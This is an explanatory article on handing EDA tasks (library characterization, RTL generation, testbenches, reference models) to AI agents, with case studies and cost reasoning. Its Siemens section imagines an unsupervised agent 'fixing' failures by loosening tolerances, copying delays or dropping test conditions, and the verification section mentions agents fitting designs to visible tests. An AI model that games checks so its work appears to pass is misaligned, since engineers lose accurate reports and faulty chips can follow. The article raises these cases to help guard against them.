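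Cadence claims that ChipStack makes RTL validation more than 40 times faster, and its baseline is clearer: a typical five-week verification loop at Nvidia, cut to less than a day. But the announcement describes what Nvidia's engineers "will use", and Nvidia also supplies the models and the sandbox that ChipStack runs on. One of the smallest claims may be the most useful, because it specifies what the customer tried and for how long. Daniel Cummings of the chip company Tenstorrent reports that ChipStack cut formal verification time by up to 4X during a three-month evaluation on three critical blocks, though he was speaking in a vendor's press release, which CIMdata republished.

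Even a true 50X speedup across all functional verification would make the whole project a little less than twice as fast. Verification takes an average of 49% of project time on custom chips, according to the 2026 Siemens EDA survey. If nothing else changed, a 100-week project would take 52 weeks, with 51 weeks of other work and about one of verification.

Burke wants to see named customers and audited baselines behind the 50X figure. In *Agentic AI and the Future of Chip Design*, Rajendiran (2026) reports a broader complaint from several members of a June 2026 industry panel. They said the industry lacks common benchmarks for AI-generated designs and verification environments, so buyers may end up comparing marketing claims. Until such benchmarks exist, a team can get a better estimate by running an agent on a block it has already finished and counting engineers' review hours as well as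 the agent's run time.

### An overnight run with nobody to ask

Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes an engineer delegating almost all of library characterization. A cell library is the set of ready-made logic gates from which synthesis builds a chip. To characterize it, engineers simulate each gate at many combinations of manufacturing process, voltage and temperature (PVT) and record its delay and power in Liberty files, which later supply the gate delays for timing analysis. Siemens estimates that this work has typically taken several full-time engineers and weeks of computing.

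The engineer in the example tells the agent to characterize the libraries across all PVTs and to "verify, debug, and fix any problems". The engineer adds "I am going to bed" and tells the agent to resolve any issues on its own. The agent sets up the configuration, makes trial runs, starts the simulations, investigates failures using written instructions called skill files, and delivers the result. Siemens reports that set-up now takes minutes instead of hours, trial runs hours instead of days, and the full flow days instead of weeks. It claims an overall speed-up of more than 10X and a 5 to 10 times reduction in the cost of running the language models, with a further 25% saving from tuning the agent's skills and tools.

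Siemens calls its agents "self-verifying" because, it says, its simulation engines check their decisions at every step. The engines should compute the right delay for the inputs they receive. The instruction to fix any problems is the weak point, because it doesn't define what counts as a fix. Suppose the simulation of one gate fails at low voltage and −40 °C. The agent might correct a script that points to an old device model. It might instead loosen the simulator's tolerance until the run finishes, copy the delay from a neighbouring temperature, or drop that condition from the list. Any of these would produce a complete set of files by morning, but only the first is clearly a repair.

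A wrong delay in a Liberty file is a serious error because it affects every chip that uses the gate, and timing analysis uses the file's values without checking them. But the files are fairly easy to check. An engineer can use a separate script to re-simulate a random sample of gates, compare the new library with the previous release, and look for physically implausible results, such as a gate that gets faster when it drives a larger load. Until other teams start using the library, the engineer can also discard it and start again.

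So this is a good job to delegate, but with a better prompt. The engineer could let the agent correct file paths, restart crashed jobs and request more memory, but tell it to leave any change to tolerances, PVT conditions or gate netlists for the morning. The agent can work on the other gates in the meantime, so the restriction shouldn't delay the job much.

### For and against full autonomy

The people most enthusiastic about autonomy tend to sell it. Paul Cunningham, who runs Cadence's verification business, describes a move from AI that assists engineers to "autonomous virtual engineers" that do real design and verification work. Krishnamoorthy quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia looking forward to renting a million chip-designer agents from Synopsys. Nvidia is a customer because it designs chips, but it also sells the hardware the agents run on.

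There are still serious arguments for delegating work to agents. An agent that has to wait for approval at two in the morning loses most of the night. Agents can also try far more design options than a team has time for, and several members of the June panel thought this might be AI's greatest contribution. Starr points out that a modern chip has more interacting variables than any one engineer can keep in mind, so leaving every decision to a person doesn't guarantee good decisions.

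By contrast, Harry Foster of Siemens EDA considers full autonomy for RTL verification neither realistic nor desirable, because specifications are incomplete, engineers rely on unwritten assumptions, and whether results are "good enough" is rarely a yes-or-no matter (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Foster would let agents plan and run bounded tasks, with fixed approval points and sign-off left to engineers. Murphy (2026) reports in *Siemens Reveals Agentic Questa* that Abhi Kolpekwar, who heads Siemens' digital verification business, also recommends human checkpoints, along with guardrails built from formal verification and simulation tools that don't use AI.

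Siemens published its account of the sleeping engineer eight days after Foster's article. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a simulator can calculate the correct delay for a gate at a given voltage and temperature, while the decision to stop testing a processor depends on how much risk the company will accept. Better models will probably spot more gaps in a specification, but they can't work out from the RTL alone what a customer would tolerate.

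On the June panel, which included executives from start-ups that sell chip-design agents, nobody argued that fully autonomous tape-outs were imminent, and most wanted people to stay in the loop. The panel also raised a longer-term problem, because agents are likely to take over the documentation, repetitive coding and routine verification that junior engineers do now, while companies will still need experienced people to judge the results. In Synopsys' *AI in Engineering*, Shankar Krishnamoorthy compares the change to chefs becoming "good food critics", but most engineers who can judge this work today spent years doing it themselves. The companies on Siemens' panel were more hopeful and reported that AI helps junior designers learn faster.

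### Five questions to ask about a task

"Verification" and "physical design" are too broad to delegate or withhold as a whole, since each includes both tasks that a tool can check and decisions that it can't. Asking five questions about each task works better.

1. Is there a cheap check that the agent does not control? If an agent rewrites a netlist, someone else can run an equivalence check against the old one. A test plan has no such check, and an experienced person has to read it and notice what is missing.
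2. Can the team undo the step? Version control makes it easy to reverse an edit to RTL. Nobody can recall a layout once the masks are made, or a confidential file after it has gone to an outside server. Other steps get harder to undo with time, such as releasing a library that ten teams then build on.
3. Is the goal fully written down? "No DRC violations under this rule file, no new waivers" is complete. "Adequate coverage" isn't. One way to find out is to ask whether two engineers with only the written goal would accept and reject the same results.
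4. May the model see the data? The companies on Siemens' panel wanted AI systems to run inside their own data centres, respect the limits on what each user and project may see, and comply with export controls. An agent that searches a company-wide archive could otherwise show an engineer files that the engineer has no right to open.
5. What does a false pass cost? A log filed under the wrong bug may waste an afternoon, but a path wrongly exempted from timing analysis can lead to a respin.

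If the answer to question 4 is no, the task has to go to a local model or stay with people. Otherwise, the first and last questions matter most. A team can do without an independent check if a mistake would waste an afternoon, but not if it would mean paying for a new set of masks. If the goal is vague, the agent can still prepare a draft or proposal for someone to decide on.

The table applies the questions to ten common tasks. The answers are judgements about a typical team, and some would differ for a company with an unusually good reference model or an unusually strict PDK agreement.

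| Task | Check outside the agent's control | Can the team undo it? | Goal written down? | Data concern | Cost of a false pass | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting failures from a regression | Rerun one test per group | Yes | Mostly | Logs may quote purchased code | Hours or days | Agent |
| Writing report scripts | Run on a known result | Yes | Yes | Low | Hours, more if the script hides failures | Agent |
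| Fixing lint errors in RTL | Equivalence check | Yes | Mostly | RTL is confidential | Low if the check runs | Agent |
| Characterizing a cell library | Simulate a sample again | Until release | Yes, if tolerances and PVTs are fixed | PDK | Wrong timing in many chips | Local agent; engineer checks a sample |
| Repairing DRC violations | Rerun DRC, LVS and extraction | Until tape-out | Yes | PDK | Respin | Local agent, rule file locked |
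| Closing timing | Separate timing run, equivalence check | Until tape-out | Yes, if constraints are right | Netlist and PDK | Respin | Local agent, constraints locked |
| Writing RTL for a small block | Separate reference model, if one exists | Yes | Seldom completely | Specification | Respin | Agent, with separate tests |
| Drafting a test plan | Expert reading only | Yes | No | Specification | An untested feature | Agent drafts; engineers decide |
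| Exempting a path from timing analysis | Partial | Until tape-out | Seldom | Design intent | Respin | Agent proposes; engineer decides |
| Approving a waiver | None that is cheap | Until tape-out | No | PDK, customer terms | Respin or field failures | Named person |

A single product can include tasks from both ends of the table. When the Questa lint agent suggests a fix, an equivalence check can confirm that the circuit still behaves as before. A suggested waiver removes the warning without changing the circuit, so an equivalence check can't show whether the waiver is justified.

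### When delegation stops paying

The five questions can't settle how much a false pass matters compared with the hours saved. A rough expected-cost calculation can help:

expected cost = cost of the work + cost of checking it + (false-pass rate × share that later checks miss × cost of an escape)

The false-pass rate here is the chance that a task ends in a false pass. An escape is a fault that gets through all later checks and into the finished chip.

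All the numbers in this example are invented. The task is to repair the timing violations in one block. An engineer takes 40 hours at $150 an hour, for a total of $6,000, and has a false-pass rate of 1%. An agent costs $500 to run and its work takes an engineer six hours to review, for a total of $1,400, but its false-pass rate is 4%. Later checks miss 5% of false passes, and each one that escapes costs $2 million.

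For the engineer, the risk adds 0.01 × 0.05 × $2 million = $1,000, which makes $7,000 in total. For the agent it adds 0.04 × 0.05 × $2 million = $4,000, which makes $5,400. The agent is cheaper, although it is wrong four times as often. Small changes reverse the result:

| Case | Engineer | Agent | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's false-pass rate 4%, escape costs $2 million | $7,000 | $5,400 | Agent |
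| Agent's false-pass rate 8%, escape costs $2 million | $7,000 | $9,400 | Engineer |
| Agent's false-pass rate 4%, escape costs $10 million | $11,000 | $21,400 | Engineer |
| As the row above, plus a $1,000 independent check | $7,500 | $4,400 | Agent |

If an escape costs $2 million, the agent stops being worthwhile when its false-pass rate exceeds 5.6%. If the rate is 4%, the agent stops being worthwhile when an escape costs more than about $3.1 million. A team could therefore be right to delegate this task on one chip but not on another where an escape costs more, even with the same agent and the same block.

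In the last row, both the engineer's work and the agent's go through an extra check that catches 90% of false passes. With this check, delegation is worthwhile again, even at $10 million. Making the agent free to run would save only $500. But the result depends on the check catching 90% of the kinds of mistake this agent makes. If the check relies on the same wrong constraint as the agent, it may catch none of them.

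The calculation leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which would count in the agent's favour if it works overnight. It also assumes six hours of review are enough. If the engineer needs 30 hours to understand what the agent did, the agent's total in the first row rises to $9,000, and the engineer might as well have done the work instead.

The agent's false-pass rate is the hardest number to get. A team can estimate it by giving the agent old blocks with known answers, or blocks with planted faults, and counting how often it wrongly reports success. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 5.6% break-even point, the team would need 52 independent trials with no false passes. It would have to repeat the trials after changing models, since the new model may make different mistakes.

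## Handing over digital design: the specification and the reference model

An engineer who writes RTL by hand settles many small questions that the specification leaves open. A divider's specification, for example, may define the quotient and remainder but not what happens on division by zero or in which cycle the answer is ready. An agent that writes the code answers such questions itself, usually without telling anyone. Kong and Abdelwahab (2026), in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, observe that a model's misreadings enter the Verilog without any notice and show up only in simulation.

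Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, measured how much a model's guesses vary when it works from ordinary English descriptions. They had a model write ten versions of each of five designs. Given the same inputs, the ten versions of a design behaved in four to nine different ways, and at most six passed the official tests. They then had the model turn each description into formal properties, translate these into plain English and add them to the prompt. This reduced the variation to one to three behaviours per design, and five to ten versions of each design passed. After one round of corrections based on counterexamples from a formal tool, all fifty versions passed. Harder designs gained less. On nine tasks from a floating-point unit, the full method raised the first-attempt success of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 12.2% to 43.3%.

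Models are much worse at repairing a bad specification without help. *VClare* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted contradictions, gaps and vague wording in the specifications of 156 small designs. The success rate of a small DeepSeek model fell from 81.8% to 39.2%. Telling the model that the specification might be faulty and asking it to fix the text first lowered the rate further, to 20.8%. Asking an engineer which of two conflicting statements was right helped a lot with contradictions but not with gaps, because neither statement contained the missing information.

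As an easy precaution, an engineer can ask the agent for its assumptions before it writes any code. Kong and Abdelwahab have the model describe each signal's clock, reset and behaviour, and tie every behaviour to an exact sentence of the specification. An engineer can do much the same by asking for a plain list of assumptions, each with the sentence that supports it. If no sentence supports an assumption, a person should make that decision.

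### A processor from 219 words

The best-documented attempt to hand over a whole digital design comes from Verkor, a start-up that sells the agent system it used. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report giving the system a 219-word requirements document for a small processor called VerCore. Twelve hours later, it had produced RTL and a finished layout that met timing at 1.48 GHz.

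The document called for a RISC-V processor, which follows an open standard for what each instruction does. It specified the number of pipeline stages (the steps through which each instruction passes), the memory interfaces, the process data and the layout tools. It also specified when signals arrive and leave. Inputs would be valid 70% of the way into each clock cycle. At Verkor's requested 1.6 GHz, that leaves the processor less than 0.2 nanoseconds to use them.

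The agent had more specification than the word count suggests. The RISC-V manual defines every instruction, and the agent also had Spike, a simulator that executes those instructions correctly and so serves as a ready-made reference model. The agent built a testbench that ran a program on both VerCore and Spike and compared registers and memory accesses. In one run, Spike's trace showed a value written to register x2, but the design had written to x5. The agent traced the recorded signals cycle by cycle and found that the processor had executed an instruction that a jump should have skipped. Few blocks come with a reference this good, and a team without one has to write its own.

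One line of the document required an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction (CPI). Krishna and colleagues found that without this line, the system sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much less efficiently. When they included it, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked the CPI. They concluded that a specification for the system has to be "extremely deliberate, tight, and verifiable/measurable". The clock speed target shows the effect of looser wording. The instruction was to "aim for" 1.6 GHz, and the design was still 8% short when Verkor ended the run after a set amount of computing.

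The agent also had to fill gaps in the specification. Its design proposal starts the processor at address 0x2000, which appears nowhere in the 219 words, although a real chip has to start where its boot software is. The specification doesn't mention interrupts either. Matching Spike on programs such as MD5 and CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark, tests only the features those programs use. No factory has made VerCore, and its design uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Verkor estimates that a production chip would still need five to ten experts to guide the system, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*.

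Hsu, working outside Verkor, has since done something similar for much less money. *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes using publicly available Claude models to take simple RISC-V processors to layout for a total of $9.80 in model usage. The only human input for each run was a specification of 50 to 100 lines, which included the checks the design had to pass. All the designs passed 40 standard tests, both as RTL and as gates after layout.

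Hsu's reference is weaker than Verkor's. Hsu accepted the first processor because the number of instructions it ran differed from Spike's by the same amount, 4,991, in every test. A constant difference doesn't prove that both ran the same instructions. Hsu then compared the later designs with the first processor instead of with Spike. The standard tests check their own results, which lowers the risk, but any fault they missed in the first design would have become part of the reference.

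### An accelerator from a research paper

In May 2026 Verkor published a second version of the system. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes four designs, the largest of which took 80 hours. For that one, the agent started from a research paper on TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing the memory where a language model stores intermediate results about the text so far. Verkor wanted an accelerator, VerTQ, that would do the compression in hardware. The agent worked out the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and mapped the design to an FPGA.

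Verkor presents this as a move from "spec to layout" to "concept to layout", and says the system can now spare engineers much of the work of writing exhaustive specifications. Krishna and colleagues published the full prompts, which show what the engineers still decided.

| Decision | What the engineers wrote | What they left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target device | The exact FPGA model for every design; for the encryption core, later also the ASAP7 process | How to fit the design to it |
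| Clock | 125 MHz for VerTQ; 500 and later 800 MHz for a floating-point adder; no slower than before for a network switch | Pipeline depth, usually |
| Number formats | VerTQ: 16-bit floating point for stored values, with 3 bits plus 1 for compressed keys. VerTQ, adder and switch: treat extremely small numbers (denormals) as zero | Where to use 32-bit arithmetic inside VerTQ |
| Error conditions | VerTQ: no error handling at all | Nothing |
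| Priorities | Encryption core: only throughput matters; latency, power and area do not | How to use that freedom |
| Reference | VerTQ: existing TurboQuant software. Encryption core: OpenSSL. Adder: none named | The test cases, mostly |

None of these lines could have come from the TurboQuant paper. The line on errors would worry a reviewer most. The engineers told the agent they didn't care about "any error conditions", which is reasonable for a demonstration and saves a lot of logic. But Krishna and colleagues suggest using VerTQ in cars, drones and robots. A carmaker would have to require error handling, and the agent would then have to revise the design and test it again.

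The prompts also make the agent's work look a little less autonomous than the description does. Two of them contain an instruction marked "(Later on)", so the engineers saw a result and changed the task. Krishna and colleagues find it interesting that the agent chose very different structures for the FPGA and 7-nanometre versions of the encryption core, but one of these instructions had told it that the FPGA structure would be too slow at 7 nanometres and that it would need to pipeline that part deeply.

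The prompt for the network switch is by far the most detailed. The task was to add a feature that sums numbers arriving in four packets and sends out the total. The engineers specified the packet header down to its 32-bit marker, the number of adders, the width of a counter and the order in which results leave the switch. This run also had the lowest token cost of the four, at 0.8 times that of VerCore, compared with 12 times for VerTQ. However, modifying an existing switch is an easier job.

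Even in this prompt, the engineers didn't specify what should happen if the four packets, which can each carry 1 to 512 values, have different lengths. They did tell the agent to treat denormals as zero, but the finished design's feature list includes adders that handle "subnormals", another word for denormals. This may only mean that the adders turn them into zero. A test with a specific input and expected output would have made the intended behavior clear.

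### What the tests left out

The agent wrote most of the tests for all four designs, so its misunderstandings could be in both the design and the tests.

| Design | Compared with | Tests reported | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerTQ | Python reference software; data captured from a language model | Tests of each module; one full-model case with a context of 64 | Longer contexts; operation on a physical FPGA |
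| Encryption core | A Python cryptography library | Official test vectors and about 100,000 random ones | Whether the library also checked the counter |
| Floating-point adder | A model the agent wrote with NumPy, a Python library | 918,000 pairs of numbers | Nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs |
| Network switch | Expected results in the agent's testbenches | About 23,000 packets | Cases that neither the prompt nor the agent covered |

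The full-model test of VerTQ used all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, but only 64 tokens of context, or roughly 50 words. Verkor didn't have enough simulation servers for more. Krishna and colleagues say better equipment might allow a test with 32,000 tokens, 500 times as many. Some faults appear only at such lengths. For instance, an address calculation might be wrong only in the upper part of memory, or small rounding errors might build up over a long sum.

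Even at 64 tokens, VerTQ's results differed slightly from the Python reference, and the agent had to trace each difference to its cause. Most came from rounding, a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and hardware resources, but one came from a bug in the unit that calculates exponentials. The prompt set no tolerance, so the agent had no written limit for telling an acceptable error from a bug. If the engineers had specified, say, a maximum error for each output and a maximum loss of accuracy for the whole language model, anyone could have repeated the judgement.

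A named reference model can also be unsuitable or set up incorrectly. The engineers wanted the encryption core to work only in CTR mode, which encrypts a running counter and combines the result with the data. The Python library call printed in Krishna and colleagues' paper uses ECB mode, which encrypts each block directly. ECB is a sound check of the encryption step inside CTR, but it doesn't test the counter. The official test vectors may have tested it, since the NIST publication they come from includes CTR examples. For the adder, the agent had to depart from ordinary NumPy behaviour because NumPy keeps denormals, so the reference for those inputs was the agent's own reading of the prompt.

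### Faults that a better brief can limit

Krishna and colleagues report that the second version of the agent sometimes set itself overly aggressive goals, such as an unrealistically high clock frequency. It also proposed complicated RTL changes for problems that a small change to a layout script would have solved. Similarly, when VerCore missed its timing target, the first version of the agent tried to add pipeline stages before it looked for simpler explanations.

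A specification can discourage unnecessary RTL changes by requiring the agent to check the constraints and scripts for mistakes first, then try the permitted tool settings, and ask before changing the number of pipeline stages. Performance targets need an upper limit as well as a minimum. For example, "At least 125 MHz; stop optimising at 135" would prevent an agent from spending a night on unneeded speed.

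The agent can also be too thorough. When asked how many floating-point units a design contained, it sometimes spent 20 minutes searching the whole codebase to confirm an answer it already had. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck, and their only remedy was for designers to think through the limits on power, speed and area in advance.

### Eleven messages from the human

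A University of Tokyo project shows more clearly how people and agents can share the decisions in a long design. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) started with a very simple RISC-V processor and ended with one that can begin three instructions per cycle and execute them out of order. The final processor scored 5.61 CoreMark/MHz at 130 MHz, 12% above the best published open-source design in their comparison.

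The human set the goal for each stage, proposed the big steps such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design, the RTL, the tests and the analysis. According to the records for three late improvements, the human sent 11 messages to the coordinating agent, which sent 18 tasks, 24 reviews and 10 requests to continue or resume work. The working agents ran 115 simulations and produced 29 candidate designs. These counts cover only those three changes, so they don't measure how much attention the whole processor took.

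The human could write so few messages partly because the project had a fixed acceptance rule. A candidate first had to match a Python reference model on the address and register result of every completed instruction. It then had to produce the same output in one full-length simulation and two separate runs on an FPGA board, with the RTL and test software frozen. The coordinator also had to include acceptance criteria in every task it gave another agent.

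The length of the test mattered. One candidate had an improved branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which way a program will go. It used fewer cycles than the old design in a 10-iteration trial of CoreMark, but 9.98% more over 8,000 iterations. The agents found that another part of the processor, which predicts when a load from memory should wait, had switched to a cautious state at iteration 238 and stayed there. Two board runs were enough to reject the candidate, more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed the result.

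Verkor's limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction could have the same problem, because the requirements document doesn't name a program or a run length. A fuller version would add "over 8,000 iterations of CoreMark, using the compiled program with this checksum". This would prevent the agent from choosing, even by accident, a test that its design happens to pass.

### Which version a person should read

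An engineer who didn't write the code needs something manageable to review, and high-level synthesis (HLS) is one possible way to provide it. The designer, or an agent, describes the calculation in C or C++, and a compiler turns it into RTL. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same tasks in both forms. The agents started from correct but slow C++ and had up to five one-hour rounds. The researchers evaluated the results with a hidden testbench.

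The agents' designs ran 2.31 times as fast on average when they used high-level synthesis (HLS) as when they wrote Verilog directly. Three of the 18 direct attempts failed to produce a valid design, while all the HLS attempts succeeded. Letting an agent refine the generated Verilog as well raised the average speedup to 2.62 times. Each experiment ran only once, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a simple prompt change could alter the results a lot. One of them, Jason Cong, has a financial interest in AMD, which makes the HLS compiler they used.

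One task, removing overlapping boxes from an object detector's output, shows how much the amount of code to read can differ. In C++, one model needed two pragmas (compiler instructions) to make the hardware process 256 boxes at once, and the compiler turned this into 43,914 lines of Verilog. When the same model wrote the Verilog directly, it produced 378 lines, and the design took about 15 times as many clock cycles but used about a twentieth of the logic. A person can review the 378 lines, or the C++ and its two pragmas, but nobody will read 43,914 lines closely.

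*From Pragmas to Partners* (2026) argues for HLS partly because the C++ runs quickly as software and can serve as the reference model for the hardware. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) argues against such a model because it is an extra layer that may deviate from the specification and hide decisions about the hardware. Each is right about a different kind of circuit. C++ is a good way to review a calculation such as an image filter. But ordinary C++ has no clock, so a reviewer couldn't see from it that the timer's interrupt rises one cycle late.

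Agents' later edits to the Verilog complicate the review further. In the box-removal task, one agent replaced the test a + b − i < 2i with a + b < 3i, an equivalent condition with one fewer subtraction. A reviewer can confirm the algebra in a minute and then check that the circuit has enough bits to hold 3i. But the largest reductions in running time came from complete rewrites, in which the agent discarded the generated Verilog. After such a rewrite, the C++ no longer describes the hardware's structure, although it still works as a reference for the results.

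Sometimes a person needs to read only one test case. Zhao and colleagues had a model write several versions of a design, grouped them by behaviour in simulation, and found the first input on which the two leading groups disagreed. An engineer could then decide which output was right, which is much easier than judging whether a specification is complete. On larger designs with faulty specifications, the grouping alone raised the success rate from 34.2% to 42.4%, and the engineer's decision raised it to 49.8%, still only about half.

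For most blocks, the engineer should probably review three things closely: a short reference model for the results, the rules for what happens in each cycle, and the agent's list of assumptions. The engineer should still read the RTL where the block connects to other blocks or where signals cross between clocks, because a model of one block won't show problems there.

### One requirement, rewritten

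For example, a first draft of the specification for the timer described earlier might include the requirement "The timer raises an interrupt promptly when the count reaches the stored number." An agent could reasonably take "promptly" to mean the same cycle or the next one. The draft also leaves open what happens if software stores zero, or stores a new number while the timer is running.

The engineer can settle all of this in a reference model, here a C function that runs once per clock cycle. The details are invented:

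```c
void step(Timer *t, bool reset, bool write, uint32_t value, bool clear) {
  if (reset) { t->count = 0; t->limit = 0; t->irq = 0; return; }
  if (clear) t->irq = 0;
  if (write) { t->limit = value; t->count = 0; return; }
  if (t->limit == 0) return;
  t->count = (t->count == t->limit) ? 0 : t->count + 1;
  if (t->count == t->limit) t->irq = 1;
}
```

The requirement can then refer to the model by name:

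| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | If software writes L in cycle n, the interrupt rises in cycle n + L + 1, neither earlier nor later |
| Conditions | L is between 1 and 4,294,967,295; the interrupt is low when the write occurs; no reset or new write follows before cycle n + L + 1 |
| Special cases | Writing 0 stops the timer. A new write restarts the count. If software clears the interrupt just as the count reaches L, the interrupt still rises |
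| Limits | No difference from the model in any cycle; no negative slack with a 10-nanosecond clock |
| Reference model | `timer_ref.c`, identified by its checksum; the agent may read it but not change it |
| Evidence | Every L from 1 to 1,000; 10,000 random sequences of writes, clears and resets; a formal proof for all values |
| If the agent can't comply | Stop and report; don't move the interrupt to another cycle |

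The edit that fixed the timer's slack by delaying the interrupt would fail the first line. The formal proof is included because counting to the largest value takes 43 seconds even on the finished chip, and much longer in simulation. A formal tool can instead show that if the RTL and the model start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they still agree one cycle later. Together with a check that they agree after reset, this proof covers runs of any length.

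The agent could have drafted the model and the table, but the engineer has to check them, preferably by working through a case by hand. If software writes 3 in cycle 10, the count is 0 in cycle 11 and reaches 3 in cycle 14, when the interrupt rises. The count then starts again from 0, so the interrupt comes back every four cycles if software keeps clearing it. A programmer who writes 3 may well expect it every three cycles. In that case, RTL that matches the model would be wrong, so the engineer should ask the firmware team which interval they expect before the agent starts.

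## Handing over functional verification: who checks the tests

An error in a design usually makes a test fail, so someone looks for the cause. An error in a test is easier to miss because it can make the test pass when it should fail, and engineers rarely investigate passing tests. With agents, these false passes tend to arise in four ways: the agent puts the same misreading of the specification into the design and its reference model, writes an assertion whose trigger never occurs, raises coverage without checking any results, or fits the design to the tests it can see.

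### The test plan

A test plan lists the behaviours that the tests must exercise, and an agent can draft one quickly. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a plan, typically of 10 to 20 items, from the specification and a list of the design's registers. *DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from ChipStack, which Cadence later bought, that writes its plan from the RTL instead. A plan based on the RTL can't include a feature that the designer forgot, such as stopping the timer's count when software writes 0.

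Neither team measured how many important behaviours its plans missed, so an engineer has to check the plan against the specification for gaps, especially awkward combinations of events, such as software clearing the timer's interrupt in the same cycle that the timer should raise it.

The format of the plan can make it easier to review. In *LLM-Enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs*, Müller, Liu and Drechsler (2026) have an agent turn the requirements into short scenarios with a fixed form. One for the timer might read, "Given that the timer is counting, when software writes 0, then the count stops and no interrupt follows." Each scenario must state its outcome as a general rule, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess the rule from a few examples.

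### The testbench

In spring 2026, ISQED, a conference on electronic design quality, held an online contest called the *Agentic AI Design Verification Challenge 2026*. Contestants received the RTL and specifications of seven designs, from a simple serial port to an I²C bus controller. They built test environments with AI, closed coverage gaps, diagnosed failures and finally built agents to do the whole job. ISQED measured correctness (bugs found and false alarms raised) and coverage automatically, and each counted for 30% of the score. Judges awarded the other 40% for methodology and the use of AI.

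Goli and colleagues built AgentDV for the contest's hardest kind of task, in which an agent must turn the RTL, the specification and a register map into a working test environment with a report. The register map lists each register's address, its value after reset and the bits that software may change. Ordinary scripts turn the map into expected values, so the language model doesn't have to guess them. The model writes the remaining tests, and AgentDV runs each one separately. If a test crashes, the model gets the error message and one chance to fix the test. AgentDV then measures coverage and prompts the model for one new test at a time, aimed at code that hasn't run yet. It stops after five rounds, or after two in a row without improvement.

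The team tried AgentDV on five of the contest's designs and four larger blocks from OpenTitan. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AgentDV took about 150 seconds and $0.11 per design. When the team asked the same model for the whole environment in a single prompt, it produced no usable environment for any of the nine designs.

| Design | Tests passing | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest serial port | 100% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
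| Contest input/output pins | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contest timer | 91% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Contest AES encryption | 100% | 37.0% | 93.1% |
| Contest HMAC authentication | 36% | 61.3% | 93.3% |
| OpenTitan serial port | 100% | 76.3% | 90.9% |
| OpenTitan AES | 55% | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| OpenTitan HMAC | 55% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| OpenTitan timer | 91% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Average | 80.9% | 74.5% | 88.4% |

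Goli and colleagues ran these tests on RTL they assumed was correct, so a failing test was presumably a false alarm. On average, about one in five runnable tests failed, and an engineer would have to investigate each failure. A passing test may not be a good one either, since a test that checks nothing always passes. The team measured pass rates and coverage but not how many bugs the tests would catch, although bug detection was part of the contest's score.

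Testbenches can also produce wrong results for mundane reasons. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes training a coding model on simulator results, reports that a testbench could exit without printing that the design had passed. One tried to open a missing file before it reached the design. The developers decided to count a run as a pass only if the testbench printed an explicit pass message, and they recorded infrastructure failures separately.

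In a case from *VHDLSuite* (2026), a language model wrote both a design and its testbench and got one of the testbench's expected values wrong. The design was correct but failed the test until the model fixed that value in the third round of repairs, after which the design passed all 132 samples. An agent that trusted the testbench might have changed the design to produce the wrong value.

An engineer reviewing an agent's testbench should find out where the expected values come from and what counts as a pass. Running the tests on a design whose outputs are stuck at zero also helps, because the checks are too weak if most of the tests still pass.

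### The reference model

Agents can write working checkers, but seldom on the first attempt. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests HORIZON, an NVIDIA research system in which an agent edits files, runs a benchmark's checks, and keeps or rejects the change. In one group of tasks, the agent had to add reference-model checks to a testbench. After one round, 3.8% of the results passed, and after 19, all did.

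A working reference model can still be wrong in the same way as the design. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) analysed 306 faulty designs written by language models. Larger models and training on RTL reduced the errors caused by limited knowledge of RTL, but misread specifications remained the main obstacle.

Some invented numbers show why it matters who writes the reference model. Suppose a specification has 20 sentences that are easy to misread, and each author misreads any given one 10% of the time. The comparison misses the fault only if the reference model repeats the design's mistake:

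P(missed fault) = P(design misreads the sentence) × P(model repeats the mistake, given that the design made it)

If two authors work separately and each misreads the sentence 10% of the time, perhaps half of their joint misreadings will match. The chance that both files contain the same mistake is then 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. If one agent writes both files, it might repeat its mistake 90% of the time, which raises the chance to 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, or 9%.

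| Authors of design and reference model | Chance of repeating a mistake | Missed fault, per sentence | At least one missed fault in 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authors | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Two agents running the same language model | 50% | 5% | 64% |
| One agent | 90% | 9% | 85% |

Separate authors also create more work. On the same assumptions, their files disagree about 3.7 times over the 20 sentences, compared with 0.4 times for the single agent. Someone has to settle each disagreement, and in about half of them the design is right. Separate authors also can't catch the error when a sentence misleads everyone or clearly asks for the wrong thing.

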